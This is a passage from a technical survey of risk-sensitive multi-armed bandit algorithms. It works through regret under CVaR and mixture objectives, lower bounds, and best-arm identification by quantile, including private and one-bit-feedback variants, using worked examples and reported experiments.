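PM-UCB-M does not need this gap. After an initial phase, it finds in each round the mixture with the highest score under any set of distributions consistent with the data. This mixture becomes the target, and the learner pulls the arm furthest below its target share. If the previous target still ties for best, the learner keeps it, because alternating between two good mixtures produces a third that may be worse. Tied arms caused the same problem under mean-variance. A variant called CE-UCB-M replaces the search over distributions with a simple margin and has the same guarantee.

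Two exponents determine the regret. A difference of x between two distributions changes the score by at most a constant times x^q, and the gap between the two best mixtures on the grid shrinks like ε^β as the grid becomes finer. Without logarithms and factors of K, the bounds on cumulative regret are

T^(1 − q²/(2β + q)) for PM-ETC-M and T^(1 − q²/(2β + 2q)) for PM-UCB-M.

For the Gini deviation, q = 1, and with two arms β = 2 when the best mixture uses both. The bounds are then T^(4/5) and T^(5/6). If a single arm is best, the learner can set ε = 1, so the grid contains only the single arms, and PM-ETC-M has regret of order log T when q = 1. Tatlı and colleagues use this setting to compare their work with earlier work on risk-seeking learners. The comparison is fair only when regret is measured against the best single arm, because a mixture can do better under distortions like √u.

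These rates probably overstate the difficulty. With two arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, the Gini deviation falls short of its maximum by (m − 1/2)², where m is the mixture's probability of giving 1. A learner that keeps pulling both arms can bring m to within about 1/√T of one half, so the shortfall is about 1/T per round and total regret stays bounded. Lower bounds for problems with optimal mixtures are still missing, and Tatlı and colleagues list them as future work.

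The constants are a more immediate obstacle. For the arms with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and a grid of tenths, the best mixture scores 0.25 and the next best 0.2436, so the formula for PM-ETC-M prescribes about 400 billion exploratory pulls. When the prescribed number exceeded half the horizon, Tatlı and colleagues used a fraction of the horizon instead, so their simulations test the idea of tracking a mixture more than the algorithm as analysed. With three arms and 100 runs, PM-UCB-M scored higher than any single arm under the Gini deviation and came close to the best arm under the mean. On two arms, PM-ETC-M had more variable regret, because a run that commits to a poor mixture cannot correct it.

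The grid also grows quickly with the number of arms, reaching 92,378 mixtures for ten arms and steps of 0.1. The CIRT algorithm starts with a coarse grid and refines it around the best mixture found so far, and it does not need to know the horizon. Its guarantee covers only arms with rewards of 0 or 1. CIRT also stops refining at a chosen accuracy, and the remaining error adds a small regret in every round, so the bound on total regret eventually grows in proportion to T.

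## Regret under conditional value-at-risk

Most papers on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward in the worst α fraction of outcomes, measure arm regret. A single arm is the best long-run policy under CVaR, so arm regret and path regret have the same benchmark. Arm regret also suits decisions that each affect a different person. Keramati (2021), in *Robust Learning and Evaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, gives the example of knee replacement. A patient has one or two, so the range of results from one operation matters more than the average over hundreds. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, write that risk measures applied to the whole reward sequence are harder to interpret.

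A wrong pull adds different amounts to the two kinds of regret. At α = 5%, arm B has a CVaR of −0.025 and arm A of −1.063, so a pull of A adds the gap, about 1.04, to one kind. In a long run of B, the same pull adds about 2.0 to path regret, the other kind. A's reward falls below B's 5% quantile with probability 19.5%, so A's share of the run's worst 5% of rewards is nearly four times its share of the pulls. For fixed arms, both kinds of regret can be kept to order log T.

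### MARAB: caution without exploration

Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, proposed one of the first CVaR algorithms, the Multi-Armed Risk-Aware Bandit (MARAB). After n pulls of an arm, let m be αn rounded up. In round t the learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

(average of the arm's m lowest rewards) − C·√(log⌈αt⌉/m),

where C ≥ 0 is a constant and ⌈αt⌉ is αt rounded up. The subtracted term makes this a lower confidence bound, although high scores are good. Of two arms with the same estimate, the learner prefers the one it has pulled more often. This limits exposure to unfamiliar arms, but it removes the mechanism that corrects an unlucky start.

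Suppose α = 50%, one arm's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other's is always 0.2. The first arm is better, with a CVaR of 0.25. If its first reward is below 0.2, which happens in 20% of runs, its index stays below that of the other arm for any C, and the learner never pulls it again. CVaR regret then grows by 0.05 in every round, so expected CVaR regret grows in proportion to T.

Galichet and colleagues analysed MIN, a limiting case in which α tends to 0 and C = 0. The learner pulls the arm whose lowest reward so far is highest. MIN needs no exploration bonus because an arm's lowest observed reward is never below its true minimum, so the best arm never looks worse than it is.

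The proof assumes that, for some g > 0, an arm's reward falls within x of its minimum with probability at least gx. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most log(KT/δ)/(gD) + 1 pulls of an arm whose minimum is D below the highest minimum. This bound grows like 1/D, whereas estimating a mean to within D takes about 1/D² pulls. Galichet and colleagues derive a logarithmic bound on regret in the mean by also assuming that the arm with the highest minimum has the highest mean. They left the CVaR regret of MARAB for later work.

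The MARAB experiments also measured regret in the mean. On 1,000 artificial problems with 20 arms, an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule with a well-chosen constant had the lowest regret, and MARAB at α = 20% came close to it. MARAB's results barely changed with the constant C, whereas UCB needed tuning. The results were similar on an energy-management problem, whose 20 arms were strategies for charging and discharging a battery under random demand. The cost of any energy bought to cover a shortage determined the reward, and each pull drew one of 117 recorded outcomes of the chosen strategy. Over 2,000 rounds, MARAB had slightly more regret than the tuned UCB rule, but its lowest rewards were slightly better.

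### CVaR-UCB: shift the distribution, then take its tail

Tamkin, Keramati, Dann and Brunskill restored exploration in 2019 with CVaR-UCB. For rewards between 0 and U, the learner applies optimism to the whole empirical distribution before computing its CVaR. Keramati sets out the steps. After N pulls of an arm, the learner computes the width of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band,

ε = √(ln(2T²)/(2N)),

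and lowers the empirical distribution function by ε at every reward below U, stopping at 0. This amounts to taking the lowest ε fraction of the rewards and replacing them with U. The learner then computes the CVaR of the altered sample and pulls the arm for which it is highest.

Once ε is below 1 − α, the index is the average of the rewards ranked between the fractions ε and ε + α. For example, with T = 10,000, ε is 10% after about 960 pulls. At α = 5%, the learner then drops the lowest 96 rewards and averages the next 48. U-UCB instead adds a bonus to the sample CVaR. An error of ε in the distribution function can change CVaR by Uε/α, so a bonus that covers this error is 2U in this example, twice the range of the rewards. The band method adapts to the shape of the distribution. If an arm gives a reward of 0 in 40% of pulls and α = 25%, a shift of 10% leaves its estimated CVaR at 0, while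 a bonus would raise it.

Keramati gives two bounds on the CVaR regret of CVaR-UCB, one for fixed arms and one for the worst case:

Σᵢ 4U²·ln(√2·T)/(α²Δᵢ) + 3·Σᵢ Δᵢ and (4U/α)·√(KT·ln(√2·T)) + 3KU,

with the first sum over the wrong arms. At α = 1 these are the usual bounds for the mean, up to constants. At α = 5%, the first bound's main term is 400 times larger for the same gap and the second's is 20 times larger.

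The first bound does not account for the advantage of shifting the distribution. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, replace U with the distance from the lowest possible reward to the wrong arm's quantile at a level slightly above α. For A and B, with rewards confined to an interval of length 8 around A's mean, this lowers the bound on pulls of A from about 95,000·log T to about 9,500·log T.

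Applying the band directly to A's distribution lowers this further. With high probability, A's index is at most the average of its true quantiles between 2ε and 2ε + α. This average drops below B's CVaR once 2ε is below 12.8%, which takes about 240·log T pulls.

In simulations with three truncated normal arms, CVaR-UCB had roughly a tenth of the regret of U-UCB at α = 25% and α = 5%. It also beat Brown-UCB, a bonus method whose regret bound for fixed arms grows like 1/α instead of 1/α².

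### A smaller α gives a wider gap and fewer useful rewards

Only about αN of an arm's N rewards fall in its worst α fraction. The gap between A and B also widens as α falls, because A has the larger standard deviation. The table gives the gap, the number of tail rewards in 1,000 pulls of A, and the standard error of A's estimated CVaR after those pulls.

| α | CVaR gap between B and A | Tail rewards of A | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
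|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 500 | 0.037 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 200 | 0.048 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 100 | 0.061 | 14.0 |
| 5% | 1.04 | 50 | 0.078 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 10 | 0.145 | 9.6 |

The arms are easiest to separate at around α = 10%. Below that, the gap between them is wider, but so few rewards fall in the tail that the arms are harder to separate. Above about 81%, A becomes the better arm.

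### The lower bound

Baudry and colleagues prove the CVaR case of the lower bound that Chang and Tan state for general risk measures. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a given class must pull each suboptimal arm i at least about (log T)/Kᵢ times. Here Kᵢ is the smallest KL divergence from arm i's distribution to a distribution in the class whose CVaR is at least that of the best arm.

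Kᵢ depends on which distributions the learner considers possible. If it knows that all arms are normal, Kᵢ is the divergence from A to the nearest normal distribution that matches B's CVaR. That distribution has mean 1.47 and standard deviation 0.72. Its mean is higher than A's and its spread is smaller because changing both gives a smaller divergence than changing only one. The divergence is 0.34, so the learner needs about 2.9·log T pulls of A, far fewer than the 240·log T in the guarantee for CVaR-UCB.

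Arm C pays −5 with probability 4% and 1.2 otherwise. It trails B by 3.7, much more than A does, but all the evidence against it comes from the rare −5 payments. If the learner knows the two possible payments, only their probabilities are uncertain, and C would match B's CVaR if the probability of −5 were just under 1%. The divergence between that case and the true one is 0.026, so the learner needs about 38·log T pulls of C. The band argument for CVaR-UCB gives an upper bound of about 4,400·log T, because its band is as wide near a probability of 4% as near 50%, although samples determine small probabilities much more precisely.

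### Thompson sampling by reweighting past rewards

Baudry and colleagues give two algorithms that attain the lower bound, including its constant. One of them, M-CVTS, is for arms with a known finite set of possible rewards. It follows the same steps as Chang and Tan's ρ-MTS, with CVaR as the risk measure.

B-CVTS handles continuous rewards between 0 and a known upper limit. It corresponds to ρ-NPTS and needs no model of the distribution's shape. To score an arm, the learner takes the arm's past rewards plus one artificial reward at the upper limit, gives them random weights that sum to 1, with all combinations equally likely, and computes the CVaR of the weighted list. Suppose the past rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the limit is 1, and α = 50%, so the CVaR is the average over the worst half. Equal weights would give 0.35. Weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.5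 = 0.44, and swapping the first two weights gives 0.26.

The random weights provide the exploration, as posterior draws do in ordinary Thompson sampling. After n pulls of wrong arm i, the probability that its weighted CVaR reaches the best arm's CVaR is about exp(−n·Kᵢ). This probability falls to 1/T after (log T)/Kᵢ pulls, which is the number in the lower bound.

For the mean, Riou and Honda had already proved the corresponding result. CVaR is harder because it is not linear in the weights, and the set of weights that give a CVaR of at least c is not convex. Baudry and colleagues use the formula for CVaR as a maximum, written here with the shortfall of the reward:

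CVaR = max over x of [ x − (1/α)·E[(x − X)⁺] ],

where (x − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the reward below x, or zero if there is none. For a fixed x, the expression in brackets is linear in the weights, and the set where it reaches c is convex. Only the rewards on the list need checking as values of x, so the full set is a finite union of convex sets, and they bound the probability of each one.

*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses the posterior-sampled CVaR in tree search, a planning method that simulates possible sequences of decisions. It adds an exploration bonus because the rewards from a choice change as the search improves later decisions.

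### Experiments, including maize planting

On 1,000 random problems with five arms and rewards in steps of 0.1, M-CVTS had an average regret of about 39 after 10,000 rounds at α = 10%, compared with about 220 for CVaR-UCB and more than 600 for U-UCB.

A harder test used 30 arms, each a mixture of ten truncated normal distributions, at α = 5%. When the horizon rose from 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, the regret of B-CVTS rose only from 211 to 264. CVaR-UCB's regret rose from 2,016 to 6,894 and U-UCB's from 2,150 to 8,493, so both were still accumulating regret almost as fast as at the start. The width of the band explains this for CVaR-UCB. With 10,000 pulls spread evenly over 30 arms, each arm has about 333 pulls and ε is about 17%. The learner then ranks the arms by their rewards between the 17th and 22nd percentiles, which do not directly measure the worst 5%.

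The third test simulated small-scale farmers choosing when to plant maize on poor sandy soil without irrigation. The arms were four planting dates, and the reward was the yield that DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator, produced under randomly generated weather. The yield distributions had several peaks, one close to zero from failed harvests. Baudry and colleagues set the upper limit on yield at 10 tonnes per hectare.

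Planting on day 87 of the year gave the highest average yield, 3,629 kg per hectare against 3,586 for day 102. But in the worst 20% of seasons, day 102 gave 1,515 kg and day 87 only 1,059. Day 102 was also best at α = 5% and α = 80%. The table shows the regret after 10,000 plantings, in tonnes per hectare and averaged over 1,040 runs. The last column is the regret from choosing a date at random each time, calculated from the simulated CVaRs.

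| α | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,128 | 760 | 192 | 3,203 |
| 20% | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 | 6,028 |
| 80% | 1,411 | 888 | 287 | 3,695 |

At α = 5%, U-UCB learned almost nothing in 10,000 plantings, while B-CVTS lost about 19 kg per planting on average. No farmer gets 10,000 seasons, so the authors suggest advising groups of farmers and starting from the simulator's results. Setting the upper limit on yields too high made little difference.

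### The worst case over all arms

The guarantee for CVaR-UCB grows like 1/α in the worst case. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that the best possible dependence is 1/√α. For rewards between 0 and 1 and α below one half, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(1/(24e))·√((K − 1)·T/α)

on some problem, provided T is large enough. (The condition they print, T ≥ √((K − 1)/(8α)), is too weak, since the bound can then exceed T, the largest possible regret. The argument needs T to be at least of order K/α.)

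The hard problem uses arms that pay 0 or 1. An ordinary arm pays 0 with probability α, so its worst α fraction consists entirely of zeros and its CVaR is 0. One better arm pays 0 with probability α − x, which gives it a CVaR of x/α. Each pull provides about x²/(2α) nats of evidence, so telling the two kinds of arm apart takes about α/x² pulls. With T/K pulls per arm, the learner cannot reliably detect an x of about √(αK/T). It then loses x/α, or about √(K/(αT)), in most rounds, for a total regret of about √(KT/α).

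For small α, each pull supplies about 1/(4α) times as much evidence as it would for the same difference between probabilities near one half, which is about five times as much at α = 5%. CVaR-UCB does not benefit from this because its band has the same width everywhere. Wang and colleagues' Bernstein-UCB does. For each arm and each threshold b, the learner estimates the average shortfall below b and subtracts

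√(2α·L/N) + L/N, where L = log(KT/δ).

It then puts the result into the formula for CVaR, maximises over b, and pulls the arm with the highest value. The factor α under the root is valid because, at the arm's own α-quantile, the shortfall is positive with probability at most α and its variance is therefore at most α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

4·√(KT/α)·L + 16KL²/α.

The main term matches the lower bound in T, K and α up to logarithmic factors. Brown-UCB has the same dependence on α, but its bonus is valid only for continuous rewards and can be too small for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1.

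Bernstein-UCB has the better rate, but its regret bound is not always smaller. For two arms, α = 5%, δ = 5% and a million pulls, its bound is about 640,000, against 430,000 for CVaR-UCB, because L appears outside the square root. Its 1/√α advantage shows up at smaller α or longer horizons, and Wang and colleagues note that CVaR-UCB may work better in practice when α is not close to zero.

Wang and colleagues also study reinforcement learning, where each decision affects the situation in which the learner makes the next one, and CVaR applies to the total reward of an episode. They obtain the 1/√α rate only when the total reward has a density bounded away from zero. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes this condition for the same algorithm and credits the lower bound to Wang and colleagues. Without needing to locate the quantile, the new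 proof shows that the average shortfall at the chosen threshold is at most α plus an estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its average. The smaller terms in the bound still grow like 1/α.

### What the learner must know about the tails

All these guarantees assume bounded rewards, although the assumption matters less for CVaR-UCB than its bounds suggest. Estimating CVaR to within a given error requires a limit on the lower tail of the rewards. Tan and colleagues give a general error bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, but it does not cover errors smaller than 512σ/(α√n). For arm A at α = 5%, this threshold falls to 0.5 only after about 420 million pulls.

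An optimistic learner needs only an upper confidence bound, which is easier to obtain. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality holds for every distribution, and CVaR-UCB leaves out the lowest rewards, so a heavy lower tail cannot make the index invalid. Liang and Luo point out that a one-sided bound on CVaR requires rewards to be bounded on only one side, here from above. Even this upper limit stops affecting the index once ε is below 1 − α, which takes 11 pulls of an arm when α = 5% and T = 10,000. If the learner first pulls each arm that many times, the band argument shows that its pulls of any fixed wrong arm number at most about a constant multiple of log T, without any assumption about the tails.

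Logarithmic regret is impossible for the mean if any reward distribution is possible. Moving a tiny probability to an enormous reward can raise an arm's mean by any amount while barely changing what the learner observes, so the divergence in the lower bound is zero. The same change hardly affects CVaR with α below 1, which depends only on the worst α fraction of rewards.

Worst-case regret bounds need a limit on the size of losses. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 1 in one version of a problem, but in a second version it loses M with probability 1/T on each pull. The only other arm always gives 0.9. Even in the second version, a learner that pulls the first arm T times sees no loss with probability about 37%, and in those runs it cannot tell which version it faces. Avoiding the first arm adds 0.1 regret per round in the first version. Pulling it in every round of the second version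 gives a total regret of about M/α when M is large, and M can be arbitrarily large.

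## Naming the arm with the best value-at-risk at a set confidence

When the best arm is the one with the highest value-at-risk (VaR), the number of pulls a learner needs to identify it with error probability at most δ depends on probabilities, not on how far apart the arms' VaRs are. In the running example at α = 5%, arm C's VaR exceeds B's by more than 1.0, but only because C's bad outcome, a reward of −5, has probability 4%. If that probability were 5%, C's VaR would be −5 and B would be the best arm.

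### Telling 4% from 5%

A learner who names C must rule out a second version of the problem, identical except that C pays −5 with probability 5%. Only pulls of C help, and the evidence from each is the KL divergence between the two versions of C:

0.04·ln(0.04/0.05) + 0.96·ln(0.96/0.95) = −0.00893 + 0.01005 ≈ 0.00113.

To keep the error probability at δ in both versions, the learner needs about log(1/δ) of evidence. That takes about 890·log(1/δ) pulls of C (log(1/δ) divided by 0.00113), or roughly 2,700 at δ = 5%. The exact factor in Garivier and Kaufmann's bound is a little smaller than log(1/δ) and gives about 2,350. The other arms need hardly any pulls. For B to overtake an unchanged C, its 5% quantile would have to exceed 1.2, but 84% of B's rewards fall below 1.2, so two or three pulls are enough to rule this out.

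The table changes the probability of C's bad outcome and leaves its VaR at 1.2 throughout.

| Probability of −5 | C's lead over B in VaR | Pulls of C | At δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.06 | 20·log(1/δ) | 58 |
| 2% | 1.06 | 82·log(1/δ) | 250 |
| 4% | 1.06 | 890·log(1/δ) | 2,700 |
| 4.9% | 1.06 | 94,000·log(1/δ) | 280,000 |

If A and B were the only arms, B's lead would be smaller, at 0.79, but identifying B as the best arm would be much easier. The same calculation gives about 7.5·log(1/δ) pulls of A and 20·log(1/δ) of B, because 19.5% of A's rewards fall below B's VaR, far more than 5%.

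Finding the arm with the best value-at-risk requires only the order of the rewards, because value-at-risk is a quantile. *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015) applies this to rewards that are not numbers, such as patients' reports of no, mild, moderate or severe pain. These reports can be compared by their quantiles, although their average has no clear meaning.

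### The quantile gap

Papers on this problem therefore measure gaps in probability. Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, define the gap between the best arm and arm i as

Δᵢ = the largest η for which qᵢ(α + η) ≤ q*(α − η),

where qᵢ(u) and q*(u) are the u-quantiles of arm i and of the best arm. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of such η.) The definition raises the level for the worse arm and lowers it for the better one until their order reverses. For B against C the gap is 0.01, because C's quantile drops to −5 once the level reaches 4%. For A against B it is 0.047. The gap can never exceed α, since the level α − η cannot be negative.

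Nikolakakis and colleagues prove that when the gap is small, it equals the amount of probability that must move within the arms' distributions to reverse their order. If the gap is zero, an arbitrarily small change reverses the order, and no number of pulls can settle which arm is better. In the running example, the gap is zero at exactly α = 4%. C's VaR is then −5 and B's is 0.10, so B is best, but if C's bad outcome were even slightly rarer, C's VaR would be 1.2 and C would be best.

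### Eliminating arms

Szörényi and colleagues adapted a standard elimination method to quantiles. An earlier algorithm by Yu and Nikolova had to solve an integer optimisation problem in every round, and its guarantee required densities bounded away from zero. The newer algorithm, QPAC, needs neither. In round t the learner pulls every surviving arm once and computes

c = √(log(π²Kt²/(3δ))/(2t)).

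The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality places each arm's VaR between its sample quantiles at levels α − c and α + c. The learner drops an arm when its upper limit falls below another arm's lower limit. The t² inside the logarithm makes the limits valid in all rounds at once. Without it, a learner that checked after every round would eventually separate two arms by mistake and stop.

QPAC also allows a tolerance ε, again measured in probability. An arm is acceptable if its quantile at level α + ε is at least the best VaR. With ε = 0.01, C would remain acceptable as long as its bad outcome had a probability below 6%. The learner then has to distinguish a probability of 4% from one of 6%, which takes about 250·log(1/δ) pulls instead of 890·log(1/δ).

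The number of pulls of each arm grows like 1/d², where d is the larger of ε and the arm's gap, and Szörényi and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable. In tests on random distributions over ten possible rewards, QPAC needed more pulls as ε fell, but the choice of quantile made little difference because QPAC's band, like that of CVaR-UCB, has the same width at every level.

In a second test, each of 15 arms gave a reward of 0 or 1, and one arm's probability of giving 1 was 0.1 higher than the others'. QPAC needed slightly fewer pulls than an elimination algorithm based on the mean when ε was small.

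### Using the precision of small probabilities

David and Shimkin (2016), in *Pure Exploration for Max-Quantile Bandits*, bring the greater precision of small-probability estimates into the bounds. They imagine telling the learner the best VaR, v, in advance. The only thing left to learn about each arm is the probability that its reward reaches v, so the problem becomes an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1. The known lower bound for that problem gives, for some sets of arms, at least

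Σᵢ α(1 − α)/(2dᵢ²) · log(1/(2.4δ))

pulls, with the sum over all arms except the best. The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 at the median and 0.0475 at 5%. Their gap is the probability that arm i pays less than v, minus α.

Max-Q is an optimistic algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence limit on its quantile. It stops when it has pulled that arm more times than a threshold proportional to 1/ε². A variant, Doubled Max-Q, doubles the chosen arm's total pulls each time, so the guarantee has to cover fewer decisions.

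David and Shimkin describe a quantile by the fraction λ of rewards above it. Their upper bound contains λ where the lower bound has λ(1 − λ), because the proof simplifies the variance λ(1 − λ) to λ. For the top 5% of outcomes, λ is 0.05 and the two factors nearly agree. For VaR at 5%, λ is 0.95 and the upper bound is looser by an extra factor of 20. On the three example arms, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, Doubled Max-Q would quickly stop pulling A and B but would pull C more than 2.6 million times before stopping, though about 750 pulls provide enough evidence.

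The Doubled Max-Q experiments used only high quantiles, where the method is strong. With ten uniform arms, δ = 1% and ε = 0.005, QPAC needed about 18 million pulls at the 95% quantile and Doubled Max-Q needed about 1.1 million. At the 99% quantile, QPAC needed 19 million and Doubled Max-Q needed 260,000. At the 80% quantile, QPAC needed fewer pulls than Doubled Max-Q, 18 million compared with 27 million.

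### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each sample, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a set probability. The learner can therefore check the data after every sample and stop at any time. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, construct confidence sequences for the quantiles of any distribution.

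Their method turns a quantile into a coin. For a continuous distribution, each reward falls at or below the true α-quantile with probability exactly α, so the number of such rewards after n pulls behaves like the number of heads from a coin with that bias. A bound on how far this count can ever drift from αn gives limits on the quantile. With total error probability δ, the α-quantile stays between the sample quantiles at levels α − w and α + w for every n, where

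w = 1.5·√(α(1 − α)·ℓ) + 0.8·ℓ and ℓ = (1.4·log log(2.1n) + log(10/δ))/n.

At α = 5%, δ = 5% and n = 10,000, w is 0.010, so the interval runs from the 4% to the 6% sample quantile. QPAC's band for a single arm has a half-width of 0.034, more than three times as large. Howard and Ramdas also construct a band that covers all quantiles and all times at once, with a half-width of 0.028 here. They prove that no confidence sequence for one quantile can shrink faster than √(2α(1 − α)·log log n/n), so w shrinks at the best possible rate and only its constant can improve. Their second sequence shrinks slightly more slowly but is usually narrower at realistic sample sizes.

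In each round, QLUCB pulls the arm with the highest lower confidence limit and, among the others, the arm with the highest upper limit. It stops when the first arm's lower limit is at least as high as every other arm's upper limit. Its tolerance is looser than QPAC's because the tolerance lowers the quantile level for the best arm as well as raising it for the arm under test.

In simulations with ten arms, ε = 0.025 and quantiles from 5% to 95%, QLUCB with the narrower confidence sequence needed at most a fifth as many pulls as QPAC and Doubled Max-Q. The rewards were uniform, normal or Cauchy, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. Most of the improvement came from the narrower confidence sequence, and a smaller part came from how QLUCB chooses which arms to pull.

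On arms A, B and C with ε = 0 and δ = 5%, B has the highest lower limit at first and C the highest upper limit, so the learner pulls both in nearly every round. C's lower limit stays at −5 until w falls below about 0.01, which takes around 11,000 pulls of C. The learner then names C after about 22,000 pulls in total, half of them on B, although two or three pulls of B would have been enough. Track-and-Stop avoids this waste by dividing pulls according to how much more evidence it needs from each arm.

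### Naming the exact best arm

QPAC with ε = 0 may never stop when rewards take only a few values. Nikolakakis and colleagues give an example at the median where one arm pays 1 or 2 with equal probability and another always pays 2. The constant arm is best, but any upper confidence limit on the first arm's median is 2, which is never strictly below the constant arm's lower limit. Their algorithm, SEQ, drops an arm even when the two limits are equal. This is safe because no small change can make the first arm strictly better than the constant one. The gap is 0.5 under the definition Nikolakakis and colleagues use and 0 under the strict definition Szörényi and colleagues use.

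SEQ is otherwise a plain elimination algorithm. After n pulls of each arm, its confidence limits are at levels α ± D, where D = √(log(4Kn²/δ)/(2n)). At α = 5%, D must fall below 5% before a lower limit exists, so with three arms and δ = 5%, SEQ pulls each arm about 4,500 times before it can compare them. It drops A after roughly 5,000 pulls of each arm and B only after about 146,000 pulls each of B and C, for a total of nearly 300,000 pulls.

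This total is over 100 times the lower bound of 2,350. Sampling B as often as C doubles the total, using confidence limits that ignore the factor α(1 − α) raises it more than fivefold, and the larger logarithm, 29 instead of 2.65, raises it elevenfold.

Upper and lower bounds that match "up to logarithmic factors" can thus be far apart in practice. The table gives upper bounds, omitting constants, on the number of pulls of an arm, where d is the larger of ε and the arm's gap.

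| Algorithm | Pulls of an arm | Factor above (1/d²)·log(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| QPAC, Szörényi and colleagues | log(K/(dδ))/d² | logarithm of K/d |
| Doubled Max-Q, David and Shimkin | (1 − α)·log((K/δ)·log(1/ε))/d² | logarithm of K and log log of 1/ε |
| QLUCB, Howard and Ramdas | log((K/δ)·log(1/d))/d² | logarithm of K and log log of 1/d |
| SEQ, Nikolakakis and colleagues | log(K/(dδ))/d², with ε = 0 | logarithm of K/d |

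When δ is very small, log(1/δ) outweighs the other terms and the bounds agree with (1/d²)·log(1/δ) up to constants. At low quantiles, all four bounds exceed David and Shimkin's lower bound, which contains α(1 − α), by a further factor of about 1/α. QLUCB's limits narrow at low quantiles, but the proof of its guarantee relies on the wider band for all quantiles. Howard and Ramdas leave open whether the log K is necessary.

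Nikolakakis and colleagues prove a lower bound of their own,

Σᵢ 3(1 − α)²/(100Δᵢ²) · log(1/(4δ)),

for a particular set of arms. Each arm pays 0 with a probability near one third and otherwise a uniform amount between 0 and 1. At α = 5% all these arms have a VaR of 0 and tie, so the example works only for α above one third. David and Shimkin's bound does cover 5%.

The upper bound for SEQ also holds only with probability 1 − δ, whereas the lower bound is on the average number of pulls. In the rare cases where SEQ drops the best arm, two identical arms may remain. SEQ then never stops, so its average number of pulls can be infinite. A tolerance above zero avoids this.

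The experiments confirm that the number of pulls SEQ needs does not depend on the size of the differences in VaR. With two arms, its average over 500 runs was the same for normal rewards as for log-normal rewards with the same parameters, although the differences between the log-normal quantiles can be much larger. Shrinking the difference in VaR from 1 to 0.00001 in another test also left the number of pulls unchanged. In tests with normal and discrete rewards, the average number of pulls followed the upper bound with a constant of 1.5.

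### Keeping individual rewards private

If the rewards are patients' responses to treatment, the sequence of pulls may reveal something about individual patients. Nikolakakis and colleagues also give a differentially private version of SEQ, in which changing one reward changes the probability of any sequence of pulls and final answer by a factor of at most e^b. A smaller b gives more privacy.

The usual way to keep rewards private, publishing each estimate with added noise, fails for quantiles. Changing one 0 to M in the list 0, 0, 0, M, M moves the median from 0 to M, so the noise would have to be as large as the range of rewards. The private algorithm instead compares two arms by starting from the sorted positions of one arm's lower limit and the other's upper limit, then counting how many places it can step outwards before the two values no longer have the right order. Changing one reward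 changes this count by at most 1, so a small amount of noise hides it. The learner drops the worse arm when the noisy count is large enough.

Each suboptimal arm then takes on the order of

(1/Δ² + K/(bΔ)) · log((K/δ)·log(1/Δ))

pulls. By the algorithm's own constants, the privacy term takes over once b falls below about 4(K − 1)Δ, which is 0.08 for three arms and a gap of 0.01, and 0.36 for ten. In simulations with ten log-normal arms the cost of privacy was high, which Nikolakakis and colleagues partly blame on the algorithm's practice of collecting new samples in ever larger batches. Private identification of the best mean does not need the factor K, and whether quantiles need it is an open question.

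### One bit per pull

*Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) considers low-power sensors that can send back only one bit per pull. With each pull, the learner sends a threshold and the sensor reports whether the reward was at or below it. This loses no information about arm C, because a threshold of 0 separates its only two possible rewards. For arm B, the learner must also find out where the 5% quantile lies.

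If an arm's VaR lies in a known range of length R, the learner can find it approximately by binary search. It divides the range into steps of about ε/2, where ε is now a tolerance in money. It then asks whether a draw from the arm is at or below a threshold near the middle, moving down if the answer is "yes" more than 5% of the time and up otherwise. The answers are random, so the search must tolerate errors. A method by Gretta and Price finds a step where the distribution function is within Δ of the target, using about log(R/(εδ))/Δ² questions. The learner runs two searches per arm, at levels just below and just above α, to get lower and upper limits on its VaR, then eliminates arms as usual. Each round halves the distance between the two levels.

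The total number of pulls is at most of order

Σᵢ (1/dᵢ²) · [log(1/δ) + log(1/dᵢ) + log(RK/ε)],

where dᵢ is again a gap in probability, adjusted for the money tolerance. Compared with SEQ, the price is the extra log(R/ε). With three arms, R = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 5% and a gap of 0.01, the bracket rises from about 8.7 to 13.3, so one-bit feedback takes roughly half as many pulls again, constants aside. Range matters far more for the mean, where the earlier one-bit bounds that Lau and Scarlett cite grow in proportion to R. A quantile suits yes-or-no answers because its definition is already about the probability of a "yes".

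Lau and Scarlett prove that some dependence on log(R/ε) is unavoidable with threshold questions. Suppose two arms give fixed rewards that differ by 2ε. A learner who sees the rewards can tell which is larger after pulling each arm once. With one-bit answers, the learner must locate the rewards among about R/ε possibilities, and each answer at best halves the number left. A tolerance of zero is therefore impossible without further assumptions. Their other lower bound, of order Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²)·log(1/δ), holds even for a learner who sees full rewards, so the one-bit limit increases the number of pulls by at most logarithmic factors.

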